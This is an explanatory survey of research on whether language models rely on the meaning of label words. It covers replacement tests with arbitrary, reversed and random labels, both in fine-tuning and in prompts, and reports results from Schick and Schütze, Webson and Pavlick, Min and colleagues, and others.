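# Do language models use the meaning of the labels they are trained on?

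## What it means to use a label's meaning, and how to test for it

In machine learning, a label is a word or phrase attached to an example, such as "positive" for a film review or "entailment" for a pair of sentences. Older classifiers stored their classes as numbers, so the word "positive" was only for human readers. A language model reads and writes the label as ordinary text, and the word has already appeared many times in its earlier training text. The model may therefore use the word's meaning, or it may treat the word as an arbitrary tag and learn only which inputs go with which tag. Both approaches can produce the same score on an ordinary test.

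### How models learn from text and examples

A language model estimates which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next in a text. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, until it predicts a huge body of text well. That text contains everyday uses of label words such as "positive", "false" and "unbiased", so the model associates each of them with certain contexts before anyone trains it on a particular task. A label's semantic prior is the set of associations the model already has for it at this point.

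Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more targeted dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply inputs with the outputs they want, and training makes those outputs more probable. In fine-tuning by reward, the model generates its own outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. Both are forms of post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, and less from model size alone.

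With in-context learning, the user puts a few worked examples into the prompt, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. In a simple example from *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), the prompt contains a dozen short sentences, with "bar" after each complaint and "foo" after each pleasant remark. When given another complaint, the model answers "bar". Nothing in pretraining tied "bar" to complaints, so the model must have learned the rule from the prompt. A rule like this, which links inputs to labels and can be learned from the examples alone, is called an input–label mapping.

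### Answer words and condition labels

A label can be part of a model's input or its output. An answer word is a label the model must output to name a class. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with "yes" and "no" as the answer words in some runs and "cat" and "dog" in others. The model estimates $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of answer word $y$ given input $x$.

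A condition label is a part of the input that describes the example, such as its quality or who judged it. The model estimates $P(x \mid c)$, the probability of a whole text $x$ given the label $c$, and conditions every token it writes on $c$. Engineers also call these labels control codes. *Controlled Generation for Private Synthetic Text* (2025) traces the idea to 2019 work by Keskar and colleagues, and applies it to court cases and clinical notes, where the codes steer a model towards invented personal details instead of real ones.

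Answer words come from a short fixed list, and all of them normally appear in the model's examples. A condition label can be any phrase a developer can write, including one with no training examples. Evidence about answer words therefore does not automatically apply to condition labels.

### The replacement test

Researchers can test whether a model uses its labels' meaning by removing that meaning. They replace each label with a different new string throughout the training data (or the examples in the prompt) and the test data. The inputs and the grouping of examples under labels stay the same. A model that uses its labels as opaque indices, which only tell groups apart, will perform as before, while one that uses their meaning will perform differently.

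A researcher has to replace each label with the same new string in both training and testing. If the strings changed only at test time, even a model that treated labels as arbitrary indices would fail, because it would never have seen the new ones. Randomly shuffling labels among the examples destroys the mapping from inputs to labels along with the labels' meaning, so a drop in performance after shuffling shows only that the model used the labels somehow. Only a drop after consistent replacement suggests that the model used the words' meaning.

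Take film reviews, half of them positive and half negative, and imagine two ideal models. One recognises from the label words that the task is to judge sentiment, judges every review correctly and pays no attention to how the examples pair reviews with labels. The other has no idea what the label words mean, but it learns the pairing in the examples perfectly. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, gave real models prompts of three kinds: with normal labels, with "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive, and with flipped labels, so that positive reviews carried the label "negative" and the reverse. For the two ideal models the expected accuracy, scored against the true class of each review, is:

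| Labels in the examples | Model using only meaning | Model using only the mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Normal ("negative", "positive") | 100% | 100% |
| Arbitrary ("foo", "bar") | 50% | 100% |
| Flipped | 100% | 0% |

Normal labels cannot distinguish a model that relies on the labels' meaning from one that relies on the mapping in the examples, because both answer correctly. With "foo" and "bar", the model that relies on meaning can only guess. With flipped labels, it ignores the examples and is right every time, while the model that relies on the mapping calls every good film "negative" and scores 0% against the original labels, even though it has learned the mapping perfectly. Real models can partly follow flipped labels. When Wei and colleagues flipped every label, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, where a complete reversal would have given 9.7%.

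That 0% depends on which label is scored as correct. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) describes flipping experiments that count the flipped label as correct. Under that rule, the scores in the bottom row of the table are reversed, and the model that follows the examples gets 100% instead of 0% for the same behaviour. Readers therefore need to know which label counted as correct before they can interpret a percentage for flipped labels.

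### Real models mix the two

An actual model need not match a single column of the table. Gao and Gao measured the mixture of behaviors in three models that had only been pretrained, each with three to four billion weights. They wrote each prompt once with natural labels, such as "animal" and "food", and once with the two words swapped. For each version they recorded a margin, which is the log-probability of the answer that the examples support minus that of the other answer. Half the sum of the two margins is the part that follows the examples, since swapping the words doesn't change it. Half the difference is the part that follows word meaning, since swapping the words reverses its sign.

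In Qwen3-4B, one of the models, the margin averaged 5.40 with natural labels, or odds of about 220 to 1 for the right answer. With exchanged labels it averaged 0.35, or about 1.4 to 1. The part of the margin that follows the examples is therefore roughly 2.9, and the part that follows meaning is roughly 2.5. These two strong tendencies almost cancel out when the labels are exchanged, so someone who saw only that near-chance result might wrongly conclude that the model had learned nothing from its examples.

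Any two numbers can be split into half their sum and half their difference, so the arithmetic alone does not establish two separate processes. As further evidence that the processes are separate, Gao and Gao traced the example-following part to a particular set of attention heads, which move information between positions in a prompt, and found that the meaning part lies outside that set.

### What a drop in accuracy can be evidence for

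Replacement strings are never fully neutral. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, found that even "0" is associated with "negative", so they randomly reassigned symbols to classes for every prompt. They also found that numbers and letters worked better than symbols like "@" and "#", although none of these is related to the task. They suggest that this is because letters and numbers are more common in pretraining text. So when performance drops after "positive" is replaced with an odd string, part of the drop may come from the string being unfamiliar rather than from the loss of meaning.

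Swapping one meaningful word for another can also affect results. Webson and Pavlick saw models learn much more slowly with "agree" and "disagree" than with "yes" and "no", and *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing "positive" to "great" moved accuracy by tens of points. A single pair of replacement words is therefore weak evidence. A better test uses several arbitrary pairs, plus a pair of near-synonyms to measure how far the score moves when the meaning hardly changes. Flipped labels avoid part of the problem because they keep the same two words and only swap which class each one labels.

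A model "uses the meaning" of a label if its outputs change when the word's ordinary meaning changes, in the direction the new meaning implies. This is a claim about behaviour, so even a clean result does not show whether the model understands the word. Webson and Pavlick treat such differences in performance as necessary but not sufficient for language understanding, and they point out that accuracy cannot measure understanding directly. A person might understand an instruction and score no better for it, because the task is too hard or because they ignore it.

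### Learning speed, final accuracy and held-out labels

Replacing the labels can change how many examples a model needs, how accurate it eventually becomes, and what it does with a label it has never seen. It can change one of these without changing the others.

A semantic prior shows most readily in how fast a model learns. With "positive" and "negative" as answer words, a model may classify reviews well after a handful of examples, whereas with "foo" and "bar" it starts at chance and needs more examples to improve. The choice of words may not affect final accuracy, the level at which more examples stop helping, because training only requires the model to give different outputs for different classes, and any two distinguishable strings allow that. Equal final accuracy therefore doesn't rule out a large difference early in training.

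The slower labels catch up in some settings but not in others. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) tested how well models detect illicit promotion from examples in the prompt. Meaningless and inverted labels did poorly at first, but in one setting they matched or slightly outperformed the original labels as the number of examples increased. In another setting, the meaningless labels stayed behind at every number of examples tried. If an experiment stops at too few examples, slow learning can easily look like a limit on how well the model can perform.

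A held-out label is one that never appeared in training and is first used at test time or in deployment. Suppose a developer wants a model that writes honest film reviews, but has only reviews by critics paid by the studio or by a rival. The developer can give each review a condition label, "paid by the studio" or "paid by a rival", train on both sets, and then prompt the model with "paid by nobody". A model that uses the meaning of the labels could write an honest review, because payment went with a slant in the training data and the new label describes an unpaid critic.

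Suppose the labels were replaced with the codes K1, K2 and K3. Training would determine what the model should write after K1 and K2, but any behaviour after K3 would fit the training data equally well, because K3 is not in it. A model that treats its labels as arbitrary codes has learned no more about "paid by nobody" than about K3. It might still produce a passable review, for instance by ignoring the unfamiliar label and blending the two slants into something moderate. A test should therefore check whether the meaningful label does better than a nonsense label that is equally new to the model.

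This is the only one of the three measurements that matters for a standard nobody can train on directly. If developers had honest reviews to train on, a slow learner would need more examples but would eventually learn the standard. Without honest reviews, there is no learning curve or final accuracy to compare, and the model has only the description to go on. Some alignment methods rely on the description in this way. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) label training data with the evaluator's slant and then deploy the model under the held-out label "UNBIASED".

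*BC-Z* (Jang, Irpan and colleagues, 2022), an older robotics experiment, shows the difference. It trained robot arms on 100 tasks, specifying each task either by a sentence or by an identifier that was in effect a task number. Success rates on the trained tasks were similar, at 40% with sentences and 42% with identifiers. On held-out tasks, the robots succeeded 32% of the time with sentences. Identifiers had no corresponding figure because a new number gives a robot no information about what to do.

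However, a model trained on labels written in plain English may not use their English meaning. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict how individual people had rated texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness, and included each rater's age, gender, race and education in the input. These descriptions improved predictions for raters who had appeared in training, but a bare ID number improved them considerably more, and adding the description to the number didn't help substantially further. For raters absent from training, the descriptions had a negligible benefit.

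The improvement came mainly from raters whose combination of attributes was unique, so the description worked as an ID. Age or education may have little to do with how people rate these texts, in which case even a model that used the words perfectly would have gained little on new raters. But a researcher who had tested only on raters the model had seen in training could easily have attributed the higher scores to the meaning of the words.

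## 2020 to 2025: fine-tuning with meaningful, arbitrary and reversed answer words

Before 2020, developers usually fine-tuned a language model for classification by adding a small new layer on top of it, with one output per class. The layer started from random weights, so its outputs had no connection to any word. *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) replaced the layer with a fill-in-the-blank question. To predict how many stars a customer gave a restaurant, Schick and Schütze added a phrase such as "All in all, it was ___" to the review, and the model chose between "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good" and "great".

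Schick and Schütze argue that a few examples can leave the task unclear. Suppose a text praising a pizza has one label, and a text saying that you can get better sushi for half the price has another. A third text calls a pizza average and not worth its price. Either label could be right for it, because the labels might depend on quality, food or price. If we are told that the task is to spot remarks about prices, the third text clearly gets the second label. Schick and Schütze wanted to explain tasks to the model in a similar way, using prompts in ordinary language, so that it no longer had to assign "a label without inherent meaning". Many researchers came to assume that such prompts speed up learning because models understand them, much as people learn faster from instructions.

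### How a word becomes a class probability

The method has two parts that a developer writes by hand. A pattern $P$ turns the input $x$ into a text with one blank, and a list $v$ assigns an answer word $v(l)$ to each class $l$. The model gives every word $w$ in its vocabulary a raw score $M(w \mid P(x))$ for filling the blank. The probability of a class compares the scores of the answer words only:

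$$q(l \mid x) = \frac{e^{M(v(l)\,\mid\,P(x))}}{\sum_{l'} e^{M(v(l')\,\mid\,P(x))}}$$

Suppose a favourable film review ends in "It was ___", and the model gives "great" a score of 7 and "terrible" a score of 5. The probability of the positive class is then $e^7/(e^7+e^5)$, or about 88%. Other words don't affect this probability, even if the model gives one of them a higher score than both.

Fine-tuning lowers the loss $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the model's probability for the correct class. In this example the loss starts at 0.13. With "cat" and "dog" as the answer words, the scores should barely depend on the review, so the loss starts near 0.69, the value when each class has a probability of 50%. If "terrible" stands for the positive class, the correct class starts at 12% and the loss at 2.13, so training first has to reverse a confident wrong prediction.

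The ordinary classifier layer has a different disadvantage, which is that its weights start untrained. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) point out in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* that for two classes it adds 2,048 new weights to RoBERTa-large, the 355-million-weight model that most of these early experiments used. Filling a blank adds no new weights, because it reuses those the model already has for each word.

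### What the words contribute when examples are scarce

Schick and Schütze's method helped most when there was very little training data. With ten examples, the ordinary layer predicted the star rating correctly 21.1% of the time, about chance for five classes, while their method reached 52.9%. With 1,000 examples, the scores were 63.0% and 64.8%. The two methods also tied on a news-topic task at 1,000 examples, but theirs was still 12 points ahead on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that the model sorts into entailment, contradiction or neither.

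These gains can't all be credited to the answer words, because the method also involved training several models on differently worded blanks, using them to label thousands of extra texts, and training a final classifier on the result. In *Automatically Identifying Words That Can Serve as Labels for Few-Shot Text Classification*, Schick, Schmid and Schütze (2020) kept this procedure but replaced the hand-picked words with ten random words per class. With 50 examples, average accuracy over four tasks was 69.1% with hand-picked words, 57.2% with random words and 56.3% with the ordinary layer. Random words therefore improved on the ordinary layer by only 0.9 points, compared with 12.8 for hand-picked words.

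The loss varied widely between tasks. Random words lowered the score by 19 points when the model sorted questions into ten topics with five examples each, but by only 3 points when it sorted news articles into four categories.

The same work gives some reason to doubt that dictionary meaning is what makes answer words helpful. Its main contribution was an automatic search for answer words that suit the training examples. For questions about computers, the search found the sensible words "Linux", "hardware" and "software", but for the "neither" class of MNLI it found words like "she", "god" and "Georgia". Models trained with the words it found still scored 62.4% on MNLI, close to the 63.9% for hand-picked words. The other two MNLI classes did get some sensible words, such as "but" and "Yes", and these may explain most of that accuracy. Still, a semantic prior can include associations that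 no dictionary would list, and a model may be able to use those as well.

Gao, Fisch and Chen ran a simpler test on film reviews, with 16 examples per class and the pattern "It was ___". They trained on five random samples of examples for each pair of words:

| Word for positive / negative | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| great / terrible | 92.7% | 0.9 |
| good / bad | 92.5% | 1.0 |
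| cat / dog | 91.5% | 1.4 |
| dog / cat | 86.2% | 5.4 |
| terrible / great | 83.2% | 6.9 |
| No answer words (ordinary layer) | 81.4% | 3.8 |

The order is what one would expect if models use the words' meaning, but the size of the effect depends on which animal stands for praise. Neither animal has anything to do with film criticism, yet swapping them changed the average by 5.3 points, so losing the words' meaning lowers it by either 1.2 or 6.5 points. Results for the reversed pair also varied a lot between samples, so some runs must have largely overcome the reversed meanings while others didn't. *Pre-trained Token-replaced Detection Model as Few-shot Learner* (2022) found the same broad ranking with ELECTRA, a model pretrained to spot words that have been swapped into a text. Both sensible pairs beat "dog"/"cat" and "terrible"/"great".

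Film reviews are also an easy case. Gao, Fisch and Chen reached 77.2% on SNLI, another set of sentence pairs with three classes, when "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" were matched to their natural classes. They reached 60.6% when the three words were rotated to the wrong classes.

### Instructions matter less than answer words

A fill-in prompt contains an instruction and answer words, and people who believed that models understood their prompts usually meant the instruction. Webson and Pavlick varied the two separately. Their main task was RTE, in which the model judges whether the first of two sentences entails the second. They wrote more than 30 templates (the text around the two sentences) and 13 sets of answer words, and gave the models between 0 and 256 examples. The models ranged from ALBERT, with 235 million weights, to GPT-3, with 175 billion.

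The templates fell into five groups. Proper instructions asked whether the second sentence holds, for example with the words "Are we justified in saying that". Mildly misleading templates asked a related question, such as whether the second sentence paraphrases the first. Extremely misleading ones asked whether the text was sports news or French. Irrelevant templates put an unrelated remark between the sentences, such as one about how long to boil bonito flakes. Null templates added no text.

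Irrelevant remarks worked about as well as proper instructions. T0's developers had already fine-tuned it on dozens of other tasks phrased as instructions. With 32 examples, the median accuracy of its 3-billion-weight version was 75.5% with proper instructions, 76.0% with irrelevant remarks and 72.6% with extremely misleading questions. ALBERT scored 70.2%, 72.9% and 70.8%, in the same order. Webson and Pavlick report the same pattern for every model they tried, though the gap between proper instructions and irrelevant remarks was sometimes larger. With 128 examples, the 3-billion-weight version of T5, which lacked T0's instruction training, reached a median of 80.0% with proper instructions and 74.7% with irrelevant remarks, although Webson and Pavlick's tests found no significant difference between the two groups for that model.

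Without any examples, most models were barely above chance, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they understood the instruction. T0 was the exception. The average score of its most broadly trained version, T0++, did differ between the groups. But T0++ also scored 78% when asked whether the text was grammatical, the same as with one of the proper instructions. All the sentences in RTE are grammatical, so a model answering that question would always say yes and score 52.7%.

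The models did much worse with null templates than with the other groups, so they weren't simply ignoring the templates. Punctuation may be part of the reason. The irrelevant templates put the second sentence in quotation marks and followed it with a question mark. When Webson and Pavlick removed these marks, the accuracy of ALBERT and T0 dropped substantially. A template can apparently help by marking off the second sentence, whatever the template's words mean.

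To test the answer words, they fine-tuned ALBERT and T0 with four kinds of pairs: "yes"/"no", pairs with a similar meaning such as "true"/"false", arbitrary pairs such as "cat"/"dog", and reversed pairs such as "no"/"yes". This time the choice made a large difference. With ALBERT's best instruction and 32 examples, median accuracy was 22.2 points higher with "yes"/"no" than with "no"/"yes". With many of the arbitrary pairs, models had trouble reaching a median accuracy of 60% even after 64 examples. The type of arbitrary word (first names, common words like "the" and "a", or unrelated nouns) made no consistent difference.

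The answer words could matter more than the instruction. T0 learned much faster from a template with the wrong question (whether the paragraph started with "the") and the answers "yes" and "no" than from one with the right question and the answers "cat" and "dog". Webson and Pavlick think people learn differently. They cite a 2017 experiment in which adults, given no spoken instructions, reached 60% accuracy within 18 trials on an arbitrary rule linking quantities to shapes.

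One likely reason for the difference is that a template is the same in every training example, so it can't help the model tell one class from another, and the examples soon make the task clear. The answer words set the model's starting probabilities for each class, and the wrong words make those probabilities uninformative or backwards.

Even so, the advantage of "yes" and "no" can't be due to their meaning alone, because their lead over pairs with a similar meaning disappeared only at 256 examples. How often "yes" or "no" followed a question in the model's training data probably matters too. The evidence on answer words also doesn't cover GPT-3, which Webson and Pavlick gave examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning.

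### How many examples is a meaningful word worth?

If meaningful words mainly speed up learning, we should be able to express their value as a number of training examples. Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, did this with RoBERTa-large. They fine-tuned it in three ways: with a full prompt, with the same prompt but random first names in place of words like "yes" and "no", and with an ordinary classifier layer. For each task, they used training sets ranging from ten examples to the full dataset, with four runs at each size.

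Le Scao and Rush then compared how many training examples a model needed to reach the same accuracy with each kind of answer word. If a model reaches 80% accuracy with 200 examples using meaningful words but needs 500 using names, the advantage of meaningful words at that accuracy is 300 examples. They averaged this difference over the range of accuracies that both learning curves covered.

Meaningful words were worth 404 ± 68 examples on RTE and 299 ± 81 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. On MNLI the estimate was 150 ± 252, so they may well have had no effect there. The estimate was negative on WiC, where the model judges whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, but full prompts also did worse than the ordinary layer on that task.

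The MNLI result looks unusual compared with the others. A full prompt was worth about 3,500 examples compared with the ordinary layer, and a prompt with random names was worth almost as much, so most of the benefit must have come from something other than the meaning of the answer words, such as the pattern or the reuse of pretrained word weights. By contrast, on CommitmentBank, an entailment task with only 250 examples, the full prompt was worth 90 examples, and 78 of those were lost when names replaced the meaningful words.

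The amount of training data probably explains much of the contrast. MNLI has nearly 393,000 training examples, and Le Scao and Rush concluded that with more data the model adapts to the uninformative words while still benefiting from the pattern. This also fits the finding of Schick, Schmid and Schütze that random words removed almost the whole advantage of prompting with 50 examples, which give the model little chance to learn what a new word stands for.

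### Answer words with no history

In *The Benefits of Label-Description Training for Zero-Shot Text Classification*, Gao, Ghosh and Gimpel (2023) avoided the associations that names and animal words carry from pretraining by adding new words to the model's vocabulary, named RANDOM1, RANDOM2 and so on. Each started with random internal values and had never appeared in any text.

Their training data was unusual too. Instead of labelled reviews or articles, they used short descriptions of the labels themselves. The word "finance" and a dictionary definition of business both had the label "Business", and "It was terrible" had the label "Very Negative". The model then had to classify real texts, which it had not seen in training. Besides the new words, Gao, Ghosh and Gimpel tested mismatched words, for which they shuffled the original answer words so that each stood for a wrong class. These are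 the average accuracies over nine topic and sentiment datasets:

| Answer words | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful, no fine-tuning | 54.7% | 58.8% |
| Meaningful, fine-tuned | 72.2% | 77.7% |
| New random words, fine-tuned | 65.9% | 73.4% |
| Mismatched words, fine-tuned | 64.8% | 65.4% |

Models trained with mismatched words scored higher than untrained models using meaningful words, so they learned a good deal of the mapping from a handful of descriptions per class. Compared with training on meaningful words, training on arbitrary words lowered the score by 6.3 points for the smaller model and 4.3 for the larger, and training on mismatched words lowered it by 7.4 and 12.3. The larger model was therefore affected less by arbitrary words and more by mismatched ones, but with only two sizes, that could easily be a quirk of these models.

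The effect of meaning also varied by task, which the averages don't show. On news topics, the smaller model scored 77.4% with meaningful words and 77.3% with new ones. On two-class restaurant reviews, it scored almost 10 points lower with the new words.

It isn't clear whether the remaining gaps would have closed with more training. Gao, Ghosh and Gimpel decided in advance to train for around 2,000 steps and used the same small set of descriptions throughout, so slow learning may account for part of the gaps.

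### Reversed labels in a much larger model

The early fine-tuning experiments used models that are tiny by current standards. Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben Zaken (2025), in *SALSA*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights and can already follow instructions. They used RTE again, this time with its full training set of about 2,400 pairs, and tried six ways of naming the two classes. The first symbol in each row below stands for "entailment":

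| Symbols | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 | 90.6% | 95.1% |
| 1 / 0 | 89.1% | 94.4% |
| A / B | 91.3% | 94.5% |
| B / A | 90.2% | 94.2% |
| Y / N | 85.5% | 95.4% |
| N / Y | 44.7% | 94.0% |

Fine-tuning on this much data nearly erased the effect of reversing Y and N. The natural use scored 40.8 points higher than the reversed use before fine-tuning and 1.4 points higher afterwards. The validation set has about 300 pairs, so the remaining gap amounts to roughly four answers. Scores with Y/N varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

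For the "before" column, the prompt listed each symbol next to the class it stood for, as in "0 - entailment". The model could then score around 90% with symbols such as "0" or "A", which have no natural connection to entailment. This differs from a test with "cat" and "dog", where the model has to work out the mapping from examples.

The model scored 44.7%, slightly worse than chance, even though the prompt told it that N meant entailment. If it had ignored the stated mapping and used Y and N in their usual senses, it would have scored about 14.5% (100% minus 85.5%). So it seems to have followed the mapping on some pairs and the ordinary meaning of the letters on others.

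Berdichevsky and colleagues expected the natural mapping, Y and N, to do well before fine-tuning because the letters resemble "yes" and "no", but all four neutral mappings scored higher. The model may be more used to picking a letter or number from a list. In this experiment, the meaning of the symbols mattered mainly by interfering when it conflicted with the instructions.

Fine-tuning can evidently overcome that interference, but examples in a prompt often can't. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on prompts with flipped labels, and they never gave a correct answer under the flipped meanings.

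### Why held-out labels are a separate question

The fine-tuning experiments suggest that meaningful answer words help most when training examples are scarce. With a few dozen examples, they can raise a model's score by tens of points. With hundreds or thousands, the model can learn almost any consistent mapping, and the choice of words may hardly affect its performance on the task it was trained for.

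That account covers only words the model was trained to use, because in nearly all of these experiments, every answer word in the test had already stood for the same class in training. Schick and Schütze did test models on political comments in Italian after training them only on French or German ones, but the models still answered with words from their training. Good results there show that the models could apply familiar labels to unfamiliar inputs, but not whether they could apply unfamiliar labels.

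The near-tie in the Llama experiment therefore has at least two possible explanations. The model might have learned a general rule, such as that answers in this task are reversed, and would also swap "true" and "false" if given those words instead, or it might have learned only what to do with N and Y. It would get 94% on the test in either case. Symbol tuning, a later method that trains models on many tasks with arbitrary labels, is meant to give them a more general ability to pick up new mappings.

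A direct test with the restaurant reviews would leave three-star reviews and the word "okay" out of training, then add "okay" as a possible answer at test time. For comparison, a model trained with first names as answers would be given an equally new name as a possible answer.

In a side experiment, Gao, Ghosh and Gimpel fine-tuned RoBERTa on descriptions of four topics (religion, cars, medicine and gun politics) and then tested it on the other datasets, whose answer words mostly hadn't appeared in that training. Compared with the same model without fine-tuning, the larger model scored 4 to 8 points higher on all three topic datasets but did worse on five of the six sentiment datasets, usually by about 7 points. The experiment didn't include a comparison run with meaningless names for the four training topics, so the improvement could have come from the meaning of the trained words or just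 from practice at filling a blank with a topic.

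## 2022 to early 2023: wrong, flipped and meaningless labels in prompts

With enough fine-tuning, a model can learn to use almost any word as the label for any class, but fine-tuning a model with many billions of weights is often impractical. After OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, many people instead put their examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. A Stanford AI Lab blog post describes users building prototypes within hours, such as tools that wrote code from plain descriptions or continued the pattern in a spreadsheet.

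A prompt fits only a limited number of examples, so a model had much less opportunity to learn an unfamiliar use of a word from a prompt than from fine-tuning on a large dataset. It wasn't even clear that models learned anything from how the inputs and labels in a prompt were paired. The examples might only show the model which familiar task the user wanted.

### Random labels did little harm

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models prompts containing examples with random labels. One task was to judge whether financial news was positive, neutral or negative. A sentence about rising circulation revenue should be labeled "positive", but in the random version it might be labeled "neutral". The random labels came from the task's normal list but carried no information about the sentences, so ordinary supervised training on them would fail.

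The experiment covered 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 with multiple-choice questions. A prompt usually contained 16 examples. The six language models ranged from GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. Min and colleagues used each model in two ways and counted the results as twelve models. In the direct method, the model estimates $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label $y$ after the text $x$. In the channel method, it estimates $P(x \mid y)$, the probability of the text after each label, and the answer is the label that makes the text most probable.

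Random labels lowered the scores of nearly all the models by 5 points or less. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Prompts with random labels still generally did much better than prompts without examples.

With two classes, a random label is right half the time, so prompts with random labels might still have contained some correct information. Min and colleagues therefore also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. In multiple-choice tasks, GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of the benefit of having examples. In classification, it lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no examples.

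Adding more than eight examples also barely raised scores, whether the labels were correct or random. In supervised training, by contrast, performance usually rises quickly as the first examples are added. Min and colleagues suggest that extra examples mainly help a model learn the input–label mapping, and that it can pick up everything else from just a few.

### What the examples seemed to contribute

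"Everything else" could be the kind of text to expect, the list of possible labels, or the format of a text followed by its label. Min and colleagues removed these one at a time, using random labels as the baseline.

The researchers changed the kind of text by replacing the inputs with sentences from unrelated news articles. This lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups tested. They removed the list of labels by replacing the labels with random English words such as "wave" and "unanimity". With the direct method, scores were 5 to 16 points lower than with random labels from the normal list. With the channel method, scores were at most 2 points lower, perhaps because the model never has to produce a label.

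This differs from the replacement test, which swaps each label for a new word but keeps the grouping of the examples. Here the random words had no consistent relation to the inputs, so the model had neither a familiar label nor a rule to learn. The 5 to 16 points therefore measure how much the real label words help when their pairings with the inputs are useless.

The format also mattered. Prompts that listed only the texts, or only the labels, did about as badly as prompts with no examples, or worse. But MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large with extra training on many tasks with examples in the prompt, kept 95% of the benefit in classification when its examples paired random news sentences with random labels from the normal list. Min and colleagues suspect that this training encouraged the model to use the simplest features of a prompt and ignore the rest.

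They concluded that the models mostly got the mapping from pretraining, where they could have learned to associate praise with the word "positive". The models seemed to do little learning in the strict sense of picking up the mapping from the examples, but they did learn in the looser sense that the examples improved their answers.

The Stanford AI Lab post explains the result with Bayesian inference. Suppose that pretraining has taught the model many tasks $t$, such as judging sentiment or sorting news by topic. Its answer $y$ is then a weighted average over those tasks:

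$$P(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_t P(y \mid t, \text{prompt})\,P(t \mid \text{prompt})$$

If a prompt lists film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", the task is much more likely to be sentiment classification than anything else, even if the labels are random. Correct labels are further evidence for that task, but the model may not need them. Pan and colleagues later called the ability to identify a task this way "task recognition". They distinguished it from "task learning", in which a model uses the prompt to learn a new mapping from inputs to labels.

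Recognition has limits when the labels look strange. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave models of 0.8 to 8 billion weights eight descriptions of animals, each followed by a nonsense word picked at random from a list of five. When asked to label a description of a dog, the models put 42% to 67% of the probability on the five nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog". This supports the view that examples tell a model which answers are allowed. Liu argues that it also counts against the Bayesian account, because varied nonsense should be uninformative. I doubt that this follows from the formula, because eight nonsense answers in a row are good evidence that the ninth will be nonsense too.

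### How much do wrong labels matter?

Another explanation for the small average losses is that a model that is only guessing can't lose much when its labels become random. Min and colleagues report that three of their models, used with the direct method, were not significantly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets.

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, argued that the averages concealed large effects. They ran GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, on 17 classification datasets with 16 examples per prompt. For each dataset they varied the percentage $s$ of correct labels and fitted a straight line to the accuracy $y$:

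$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

They call the slope $\beta_1$ the label-correctness sensitivity. If it is 0, wrong labels do not lower accuracy. In their set-up, its average was as high as 0.309, so going from entirely correct to entirely wrong labels would lower accuracy by about 31 points. Values for individual datasets ranged from slightly below 0 to 0.815.

SST-2, a set of film reviews split about evenly between positive and negative, shows how different two models can be:

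| Labels in the prompt | GPT-J (6B) | GPT-NeoX (20B) |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 75.5% | 74.5% |
| All correct | 90.3% | 88.3% |
| 75% correct | 75.8% | 78.4% |
| 50% correct | 59.4% | 70.8% |
| 25% correct | 61.7% | 70.9% |
| All wrong | 49.4% | 70.7% |

A line through these averages has a slope of about 0.38 for GPT-J and 0.17 for GPT-NeoX. GPT-J did worse with half the labels wrong than with no examples, which is the opposite of the overall pattern Min and colleagues found.

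Yoo and colleagues also wanted to know how much of the benefit of examples depends on correct labels. They defined a ground-truth label effect ratio:

$$\text{GLER} = \frac{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{none}}}$$

The ratio is the loss from random labels divided by the gain from correctly labelled examples. GPT-NeoX scored 84.9% on SST-2 with random labels, a loss of 3.3 points against a gain of 13.7, so its ratio is about 0.24. For GPT-J, which scored 53.6%, the loss was more than twice the gain, but Yoo and colleagues cap the ratio at 1.

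These figures are noisy. Random labels on SST-2 are correct about half the time, so GPT-NeoX should have scored about the same with them as with labels that were exactly 50% correct, but it scored 14 points higher with the random labels. Each figure is an average of five runs, and the standard deviation between runs was more than 10 points.

The most dramatic result may come mainly from changed label frequencies rather than from the broken mapping between inputs and labels. On a dataset of posts from a white supremacist forum, GPT-NeoX's accuracy fell from 85.0% with correct labels to 13.2% with wrong ones. About 89% of the test posts belong to one class, and making every label wrong also removes the common label from most of the examples in the prompt. When Yoo and colleagues instead shuffled the labels within each prompt, which keeps their frequencies the same, accuracy was 89.5%, exactly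 the score a model gets by always choosing the common class.

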